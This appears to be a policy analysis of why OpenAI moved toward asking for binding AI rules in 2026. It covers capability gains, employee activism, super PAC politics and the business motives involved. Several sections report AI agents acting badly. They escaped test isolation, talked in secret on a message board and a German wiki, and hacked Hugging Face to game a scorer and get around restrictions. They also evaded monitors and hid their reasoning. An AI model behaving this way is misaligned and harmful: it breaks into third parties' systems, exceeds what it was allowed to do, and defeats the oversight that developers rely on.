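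If Congress adopted the September request with the June terms on preemption, federal law would limit what states could demand. The developer in the break-in example would have to notify the software company, but California probably could not require it to report the break-in to the state.

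## Did stronger models and safety incidents cause the change?

OpenAI attributed the change to AI models becoming much more capable. On September 9, Lehane wrote that "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen" had led the company to endorse some California bills it had previously declined to support. As evidence that policy had to move faster, he cited GPT-6 Astra, signs that AI was speeding up OpenAI's research, and an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He did not mention the July break-in at Hugging Face, although one of his proposals closely fits that incident.

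### The evidence OpenAI cited

OpenAI said on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). As its Preparedness Framework required, the company slowed Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. It also paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements.

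OpenAI released Astra on September 3. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was its first model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior. But it had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI checks for signs of misbehavior, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

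The claim about research rests on figures that OpenAI published on September 6 in *Research acceleration* (2026). The company announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's research agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

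Running time doesn't measure output, since an agent can spend hours on something that fails. People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks from the previous six months that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than these figures. They are strong evidence that its researchers had handed a lot of work to agents, but weaker evidence of how much faster new models would arrive.

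In *An Alien Mind*, published the same day, Pachocki (2026) connected stronger models to binding rules. Based on internal results he did not describe, he strongly expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that OpenAI was losing its ability to rely on reading models' reasoning, because models now mix it with messages to people and other AI systems, are better at manipulating it, and can do more without writing anything down.

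He called for "extreme caution". He thought no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wanted to turn companies' own safety frameworks into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described the essay as a call for both voluntary slowdowns and mandatory rules.

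### Why stronger models might call for binding rules

Competition makes OpenAI's explanation more persuasive. A developer that slows down alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Anthropic gave a similar reason in February when it dropped a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, Axios reported. A law would bind the rivals too. A company that once thought it could manage the risks itself might therefore start asking for regulation when its models began to worry it, because it would not have expected to need a costly slowdown until then.

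OpenAI had just gone through such a slowdown and found that restricting one model does not necessarily slow a company. In the week after it tightened security for Astra, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, according to OpenAI. But researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The company concluded that debates about the pace of AI should also consider where the freed computing power goes.

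This account also fits OpenAI's long-standing view that a developer's duties should depend on what its models can do. If Astra reached a level of capability that earlier models had not, the company could ask for stricter rules in September without admitting that it had been wrong to oppose them before.

The explanation fits some of the California bills better than others, though. Pachocki wanted outside auditors to help enforce safety standards, which is a good reason to support SB 813 and AB 1405. But a model's skill at hacking or research seems an unlikely reason to reconsider SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots. Lehane doesn't say which bills OpenAI had reconsidered, so he may not have meant his explanation to cover SB 1119.

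### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking exercises. It left off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so it could measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate and get online, and on July 11 they began attacking Hugging Face.

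METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

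An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Astra was not involved, so the break-in and Astra's test results were separate evidence that models had become dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI learned of them within three weeks of each other.

OpenAI and METR gave different accounts of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) said, when it disclosed its role on July 21, that the models had been trying to obtain solutions to the test. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but expected the scorer to also check whether the answers had been obtained legitimately.

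OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents attacked another company to get around an obstacle that did not exist. METR's explanation is more convincing because it draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, whereas OpenAI's was a preliminary finding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later gave a similar account. Both explanations describe agents trying to cheat on a test, not planning to harm Hugging Face, but nobody had told them to attack it. Some agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, while others refused.

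METR's investigation had limits. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13, which left out the earlier behavior during training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to go through the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report noted.

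METR also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced its drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, that the investigators' access was "entirely at OpenAI's discretion" and that they wanted to stay on good terms with the company. This dependence on OpenAI is a good argument for the independent assessments the company had already proposed in June, as long as the law gives assessors a right to the evidence.

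### What the break-in cost OpenAI

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the break-in and Astra's possible critical rating as two separate reasons for slowing down, and added that the company's rapid research progress had made the work more urgent. OpenAI now monitored all tool-using training and testing of models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that the monitoring took extra computing power equal to about 20% of the computing power being monitored.

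The company also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. By August 7, the incident had become a public relations crisis costing OpenAI millions, according to *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026). State attorneys general were demanding documents, and lawsuits followed.

The break-in therefore gave OpenAI two reasons to change its policy after July. It was direct evidence that the company's agents could do in the real world what tests had suggested, and it made resistance to regulation harder to defend in public. Either reason would lead a company to ask for stricter rules, so we can't tell from the request alone which mattered more.

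### What OpenAI knew before July

OpenAI had several warnings. Its agents left their first messages for one another on May 12, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network. Axios reported that the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

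In early July the agents' activity crashed the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI's security team fixed the weaknesses it found and rebuilt the service, which wiped the board. The company then restarted its hacking tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response didn't know about the board or understand what the agents had been doing. The company conceded that it should have responded faster to the early signals. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

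Only the May warnings came early enough to influence the Blueprint, which OpenAI published on June 2, and they probably didn't. There is no evidence that the policy staff knew about them, and even the people in charge of the July security response had not heard of them. The Blueprint's incident-reporting rule also covered only deployed models. Anyone worried about agents escaping during training would probably have extended the rule to cover that.

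### Other incidents known by September 9

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a public website. Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* reported on September 4 that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. The agents used it to exchange tips on cheating at tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions, and hiding their activity. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

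Two people told the reporters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry into such activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing incidents of this kind.

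A legal duty to report the episode might have helped here. No American law required OpenAI to disclose it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and Nolan wrote that the European Commission confirmed OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, so OpenAI may have sent it only after learning that the story was about to come out.

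Other companies had safety incidents too. On July 30, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs for such cases after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents involving six runs. The following week, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Representative Lieu's office.

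The incidents at Anthropic and Meta, which The Next Web called "similar breakouts", differed from OpenAI's in how the models got internet access. Anthropic's models had it because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and Meta's because an outside testing company had misconfigured its systems. OpenAI's agents had defeated the controls meant to keep them offline. The incidents at Anthropic and Meta are mainly evidence of careless testing, while OpenAI's is also evidence that careful isolation may fail.

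METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported. This weakened one possible objection to new rules, that OpenAI wanted to restrict the whole industry because of its own mistakes. But companies did not all respond to similar incidents in the same way. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

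More news came out on the day of OpenAI's request. Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that the company's agents had used more than ten other websites for unauthorized messages. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, from January. A letter to Altman published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) expressed "serious alarm" about efforts by OpenAI's agents to escape monitoring. This news probably came too late to shape a detailed policy post published the same day, although OpenAI may have known some of it was coming.

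### Do the dates fit?

Journalists connected the incidents to OpenAI's requests more directly than Lehane did. Shah wrote for Reuters that OpenAI was seeking mandatory rules "after some of its own AI agents went rogue", but she gave the reason as OpenAI's stated concern that AI could accelerate its own development. In August, The Next Web presented the break-in as the reason OpenAI wanted California to amend SB 53.

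| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What it wanted from lawmakers |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents left their first messages for one another | Yearly audits in Illinois |
| Late May to June 3 | A team saw an agent using the message board | Mandatory federal testing |
| July 11–15 | Agents attacked Hugging Face; OpenAI had not noticed | Restraint from the states |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI traced the attack to its models and disclosed it | No new request |
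| August 7–21 | OpenAI reported Astra's possible critical rating and its training pause | A stricter SB 53 |
| September 3–9 | OpenAI released Astra and published its research figures and Pachocki's essay | Federal duties to monitor models and notify victims; stricter state laws |

The Next Web dates the break-in to late July, but OpenAI says the main attack came before Lehane's July 15 post urging states to show restraint. The company did not connect the attack to its own models until July 20, so the post is a good record of what OpenAI wanted before it knew its models were involved.

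Astra's possible critical rating also came between that post and the August request to amend SB 53, so the timing can't separate the two causes. But OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for models in training or testing breaking into another organization's confidential data, which closely matches what had happened at Hugging Face. Concern about Astra alone would more likely have led OpenAI to seek limits on who could use it or stricter testing before its release.

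The duty to notify victims, which Lehane set out in September, fits just as well. Hugging Face would have gained little from this duty, because it had detected the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. The duty would have mattered more for smaller victims. OpenAI later found that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the services' owners.

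The duty fits the wiki incident less well because it would apply only if a break-in succeeded. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agents' tampering with the site amounted to attempted hacking, but OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI seems to have based the duty on the Hugging Face incident and not broadened it after the wiki story broke.

Lehane's call for shared standards on when to slow or stop development is closer to Pachocki's essay, which he cites. But he still didn't want CAISI to be able to block a release, and he kept most of the June plan. The summer's events made OpenAI's request broader and more urgent without changing its basic design.

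### What they cannot explain

Neither the break-in nor Astra can explain the main change. OpenAI accepted mandatory audits in May and mandatory federal testing in June, before the break-in, before it announced Astra's test results, and before its agents were working more hours than its researchers. The evidence Lehane cited in September was mostly about a later period.

The gradual rise in capabilities is a more plausible cause. The Blueprint already mentioned early signs of recursive self-improvement. In June, Altman rejected full automation as a goal, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. Anthropic warned that same month about models improving themselves. In early July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors*.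 People at more than one company were therefore concerned about where the technology was heading before the break-in.

But gradual progress doesn't easily explain why OpenAI reversed its position on liability in the seven weeks between mid-April and June 2. The company hasn't pointed to any discovery in that period that would have changed its view of who should pay when a model causes a disaster.

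OpenAI's longer record is even harder to reconcile with its explanation. Between 2023 and 2025, its models improved enormously, yet the company went from suggesting government licenses to proposing a voluntary program. Stronger models may have given OpenAI a reason to want binding rules in 2026, but the earlier improvements had not been enough to make it ask for them.

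## Did staff pressure and electoral politics cause the change?

Pressure from employees may have contributed to OpenAI's turn against blanket liability protection that spring. At the time, some of them were objecting to the Illinois liability bill and to Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president was funding. Politics outside the company was changing too. The industry had failed to get Congress to override state AI laws, and many voters distrusted AI. Neither the July break-in nor any published test result explains OpenAI's change of position that spring.

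### The launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as a network of political groups with a budget of about $100 million. Its backers included Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, according to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The network planned to support industry-friendly candidates from both parties and oppose politicians it thought were holding AI back. It started in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and all but Ohio later passed frontier safety laws.

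Its leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, wanted to repeat the success of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC. In 2024, Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, a cryptocurrency skeptic, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. Such spending is partly meant to influence politicians in other races. Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, described the message as a warning that anyone who pushes for AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

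Leading the Future said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the couple had no history of giving on this scale. Federal records show that each of them gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. They gave the same amounts to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, so their donations totaled $50 million, split evenly between the two groups.

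Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave more. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (April 2026) reported that they had just added $25 million. By June, each had given $25 million in total, according to Transformer.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Lehane, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about shaping industry-friendly policies. Transformer found that Lehane also advised on creating the super PAC and its affiliates. OpenAI acknowledges that the super PAC's founders consulted him but says he has no current involvement.

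Critics give Lehane a larger role. The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, called Leading the Future his "brainchild". Obsolete quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode AI as saying that Lehane "effectively created" Fairshake, a similar organization, while working at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Transformer reported that people in AI policy believe Lehane picked Vlasto to co-lead the new group. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, which is only weak confirmation. The evidence supports calling Lehane an adviser to the founders, perhaps an important one, but it doesn't show that he has run the group since.

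### The campaign against Alex Bores

The super PAC's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Groups that favor stricter AI rules, some with money from Anthropic, spent $19 million to support him, Rogelberg reported. The money against Bores came from Brockman and other investors, not from OpenAI itself, although the article's headline calls the race a proxy war between Anthropic and OpenAI.

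Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23 to Micah Lasher. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher led 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive race. But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He had also been the favorite, and a group backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto did not claim credit and said only that Leading the Future would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

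The attacks may even have helped Bores. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The day before the vote, Piper argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026) that the cryptocurrency strategy does not work for AI. Both explanations leave out the $19 million that Bores's supporters spent, which must have accounted for some of his rise.

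Bores's campaign mattered more for its effect on OpenAI's staff, who watched it for months, than for its result. His strong showing in the primary cannot have persuaded the company to accept mandatory federal rules, because the vote came three weeks after OpenAI published its Blueprint.

### Was it OpenAI's super PAC?

OpenAI said in May that it had given no funding or other support to Leading the Future or its sister organization, Build American AI. On May 28 Brockman said the donations were his and his wife's. OpenAI wrote in its June 1 statement that it had never donated to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign. It added that it did not direct Leading the Future's activities "or have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

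Transformer reported that Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, described the relationship differently. He wrote in a text message on May 3 that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt directly with Vlasto and Moffatt, who ran Leading the Future and funded his group.

Leading the Future replied that neither it nor any affiliate had ever received money from OpenAI, and that Moffatt and Vlasto alone made the decisions. An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

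These claims about direct donations could all be true if Leamer was using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, and the money went from the Brockmans to Leading the Future and then to Build American AI. Outsiders cannot check this because Build American AI is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. This explanation also doesn't settle whether anyone at OpenAI had "a say".

The donations were legally Brockman's own, but in February he told WIRED that they served OpenAI's mission, as Obsolete notes. Congressional offices seem to treat the positions of the super PAC Leading the Future as OpenAI's. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, wrote that everyone in his field "routinely hears" those offices say what OpenAI wants and then describe what Leading the Future wants. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee known as Roon had argued that Leading the Future and OpenAI's global affairs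 team held opposite views on some issues.

This confusion was a problem for OpenAI as it prepared to ask for binding rules. A congressional aide who thought the super PAC spoke for the company would have had little reason to take the request seriously.

The super PAC also changed its position that spring, but after OpenAI did. In 2025 Leading the Future and Build American AI had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption. Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 only after OpenAI had endorsed it and legislators had passed it. It still criticized the requirement for outside audits, the main provision that made the bill stricter than other states' laws. Leading the Future then endorsed the RAISE Act, after spending millions against its sponsor.

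If Leading the Future had been setting OpenAI's policy, the super PAC would probably have acted before the company did. OpenAI moved first, which suggests that the super PAC was adjusting to OpenAI or that both were responding to the same political conditions. Transformer noted that this put the super PAC in an awkward position, because Andreessen Horowitz, its other major funder, had long argued against state regulation of AI.

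### The protests inside OpenAI

Some OpenAI employees had been complaining since February. According to the Wall Street Journal, staff criticized Brockman's donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. The super PAC's methods added to the discontent. In May, WIRED reported that an agency working for Build American AI had offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to portray Chinese AI as a threat.

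That month employees confronted Lehane at what Transformer called a tense meeting. One employee told the publication that staff had pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with Leading the Future. They had also raised concerns about the company's own policies and were disappointed by its support for the Illinois liability bill.

The June 1 statement followed. Kwon previewed it for staff that day, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. One warning in the discussion was that OpenAI could lose researchers to Anthropic.

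Some of the critics were pleased with the statement. Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment, welcomed it and said he disliked much of what he had heard about Leading the Future. Shantanu Jain, another technical researcher, said employees could now show it to congressional staff.

OpenAI had good reason to listen to its staff, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and Anthropic was hiring the same kind of people while publicly supporting stricter rules. This gives employees leverage, which Obsolete, a newsletter by the reporter who wrote the Semafor article, argues is substantial. Obsolete also argues that OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face attack because hiding it would have turned staff against the company. That argument is speculative, and OpenAI's weeks of silence about the German wiki are evidence against it.

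The June 1 statement is the clearest result of that leverage, since it gave employees the clarification they had asked for. It changed what OpenAI said about the super PAC without changing what the company asked of lawmakers, and it didn't mention Lehane's part in setting up the group. Days later, Build American AI admitted that one of its vendors was behind several anonymous accounts on X, the sort of tactic OpenAI had just condemned.

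Staff pressure may have had more influence on the liability bill. OpenAI dropped its support within weeks of employees' objections, and those objections explain the timing better than any discovery about its models does. But Lehane said the company's blanket support had been an oversight. The bill also had little chance of passing by then, so OpenAI lost little by abandoning it. The employees probably made the decision easier and quicker, but we can't tell whether OpenAI would have kept supporting the bill without their objections.

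The evidence that staff pressure shaped the rules OpenAI went on to support is weaker still. Employees demanded that the company distance itself from Leading the Future, and they objected to a liability shield. There is no comparable evidence that they asked for yearly audits in Illinois or mandatory testing by CAISI, though many would presumably have approved of both.

### Brockman's second $25 million

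Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. The money had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

On June 11 Brockman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and distracting people there. He said he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". This became public only when the New York Times reported it on September 30.

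According to Semafor's headline, employees forced Brockman to back down. His message supports this, since he described the effect on staff as a problem. But he had already missed the first-quarter date before the confrontation with Lehane in May. He also said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending decisions, and a source told Lovely that he had concerns of his own. The protests probably contributed to his decision to back down after he had already delayed.

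His decision cannot have caused OpenAI's change of policy, because the company had already endorsed SB 315 and published the Blueprint when he wrote to staff. The decision did not stop the super PAC either, which still had $31.5 million at the end of June after giving its affiliates $20 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

OpenAI's lobbying operation has its own budget, separate from Brockman's donations. The company's federal lobbying spending rose from just under $1.8 million to nearly $3 million in 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the company. In the first quarter of 2026 it reached a record $1.02 million. The totals don't show whether OpenAI was lobbying for stricter or weaker rules, but they do show that it had a well-funded way to seek influence in Washington without Brockman's donations.

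### Employees' donations

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found in federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 that some OpenAI employees had given their own money to several candidates and groups that favored regulation. The recipients included the Guardrails Alliance, a new super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with support from technology workers. Employees also gave to the campaigns of Bores and of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress in San Francisco.

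| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| Two OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC, a committee supporting Bores | $200,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's campaign | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Wiener's campaign | $93,000 |

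The employees' donations in the table come to $584,000, about 2% of what the Brockmans gave Leading the Future. At most three people gave more than two-thirds of it, so the money is better evidence of how strongly a few employees felt than of what most staff thought. The Guardrails Alliance had nearly $400,000 at the end of June and no realistic chance of matching its opponent's funds.

The Guardrails Alliance said that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to Brockman's reversal. OpenAI employees' donations to the group probably weren't an important part of that pressure, because the employees made them public in July, after Brockman had told staff that he planned to stop his own political donations. The employees' donations embarrassed OpenAI more than they threatened it, because they showed its researchers donating to help elect politicians whose opponents its president was funding.

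### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, staff at OpenAI and its rivals asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,200 employees had signed their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

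They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, with a third party to support it, rather than a pause now. They were most worried about AI systems designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They also wanted a way to check that every lab was slowing down, so that none would have to do it alone.

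*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, reports that 394 OpenAI employees signed the letter, far more than the few dozen at most who appear in the table of donations. But the letter was hardly a revolt against management, since its signers included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

OpenAI itself responded warmly. In a reply that appears in thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company wrote that the world might at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to help the government and other laboratories develop the means to do so.

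Altman was already moving in the same direction. He said the Hugging Face incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt to new capabilities.

Lehane's September call for shared standards on when to slow or stop is close to what the signatories wanted. Some staff had supported the idea before he posted about it, and Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing". Their influence looks like persuasion rather than pressure, since the chief scientist and the chief executive seem to have agreed with the signatories. The discussion also began before the letter, as the Blueprint had already said that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

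OpenAI fired Wang in October, along with two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In a letter to the company's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues wrote that until then staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", but colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

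The three had an obvious reason to contrast their firing with what came before. But they remembered OpenAI as encouraging disagreement, which makes it more plausible that employees had influenced its leaders in the spring. Their firing suggests that this influence had limits by the autumn.

### The failure to override state laws

By the start of 2026, the industry had tried for a year to get Congress to override state AI laws and had failed. OpenAI may have been more involved than its documents show. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected. After that vote and the failed attempt to attach preemption to the defense bill, companies could no longer assume that the federal government would protect them from state AI laws.

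The best-supported political explanation is that OpenAI saw state regulation as inevitable. Lehane more or less gave this explanation himself when he told Politico in May that the large states were always going to regulate AI and that the only question was how. A company that believed this would try to make the state laws consistent, as OpenAI did, instead of opposing all of them.

A desire for consistent rules does not fully explain why OpenAI accepted such strict ones. If the company had only wanted consistency, it could have asked Illinois to copy California's law, which does not require audits. Instead it endorsed the Illinois bill with audits included, although the bill's overwhelming support in the legislature may have left the company little choice.

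OpenAI also wasn't simply following the White House, as it had in 2025. On June 2, the day the Blueprint came out, President Trump signed an executive order that let the government see frontier models up to 30 days before their wider release, but only if companies agreed. Gizmodo reported that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and Politico reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks had raised the industry's objections the night before the planned signing. The final order said that nothing in it authorized a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

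OpenAI was asking for mandatory testing just as the administration was insisting on voluntary testing, but its proposal avoided licensing, which the administration most clearly opposed. Under the Blueprint, CAISI's evaluation would be compulsory, but CAISI could not block a release. Because the White House was committed to a voluntary system, OpenAI could also expect a binding one to take a while to arrive.

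### Public opinion and the midterms

AI was unpopular by 2026, but few voters treated it as a priority. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Rogelberg reported that when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI had gained more importance than any other but still ranked 29th. Kovacevich was not convinced that voters cared enough about AI for it to decide elections.

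Lehane was nevertheless worried that AI was becoming unpopular. In Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI*, the May interview in which he warned about bad politics, he proposed sharing the wealth from AI rather than regulating its risks. "People need to feel like they're gonna have a piece of this," he said.

The interview is good evidence that the person in charge of OpenAI's policy was thinking about public opinion, but weak evidence that public opinion led him to accept audits or federal testing. Most voters have probably never heard of these technical measures, which do little about the things that make AI unpopular locally, such as data centers. Public opinion more easily explains OpenAI's support for child safety laws, since parents can see what those laws do.

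Supporting AI regulation was also becoming safer for politicians. On the night Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, won his primary for the Utah Senate. By September, more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers had signed an open letter urging party leaders to refuse money from Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). Some Republican candidates were breaking with Trump to demand stricter AI rules. These events came too late to influence the Blueprint, but they could have encouraged OpenAI to speak more forcefully in August and September.

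The approaching midterm elections gave the company another reason to act. In June, Kovacevich thought Democrats were poised to take control of Congress and would probably work on bipartisan AI legislation. A company that expected stricter proposals in 2027 would have had reason to help write a moderate law in 2026. Lehane asked Congress to act before it adjourned.

Concern about the elections is a plausible motive, but there is no direct evidence for it. Weeks earlier, Lehane had expected a law in early 2027 and had said it should include a pause mechanism, which would be odd to volunteer if he feared what the next Congress would do. Trump would also still be president, and Democrats could not override his veto alone. The elections might explain why OpenAI was in a hurry in September, but they do not explain its requests well, since it had already published most of them in June.

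## Would the proposed rules serve OpenAI's own business?

OpenAI would probably gain from the rules it requested, though less than some critics think. Skeptics can argue that the rules might burden smaller competitors, reduce OpenAI's legal exposure, or make its shares easier to sell, and that asking for them brings publicity while requiring little of OpenAI until Congress acts. Each of these motives could be part of the explanation, and none rules out a real concern about safety.

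### What regulatory capture means

Critics often call this kind of lobbying regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Scholars disagree about how much the term covers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect state intervention, which would include almost every successful lobbying campaign.

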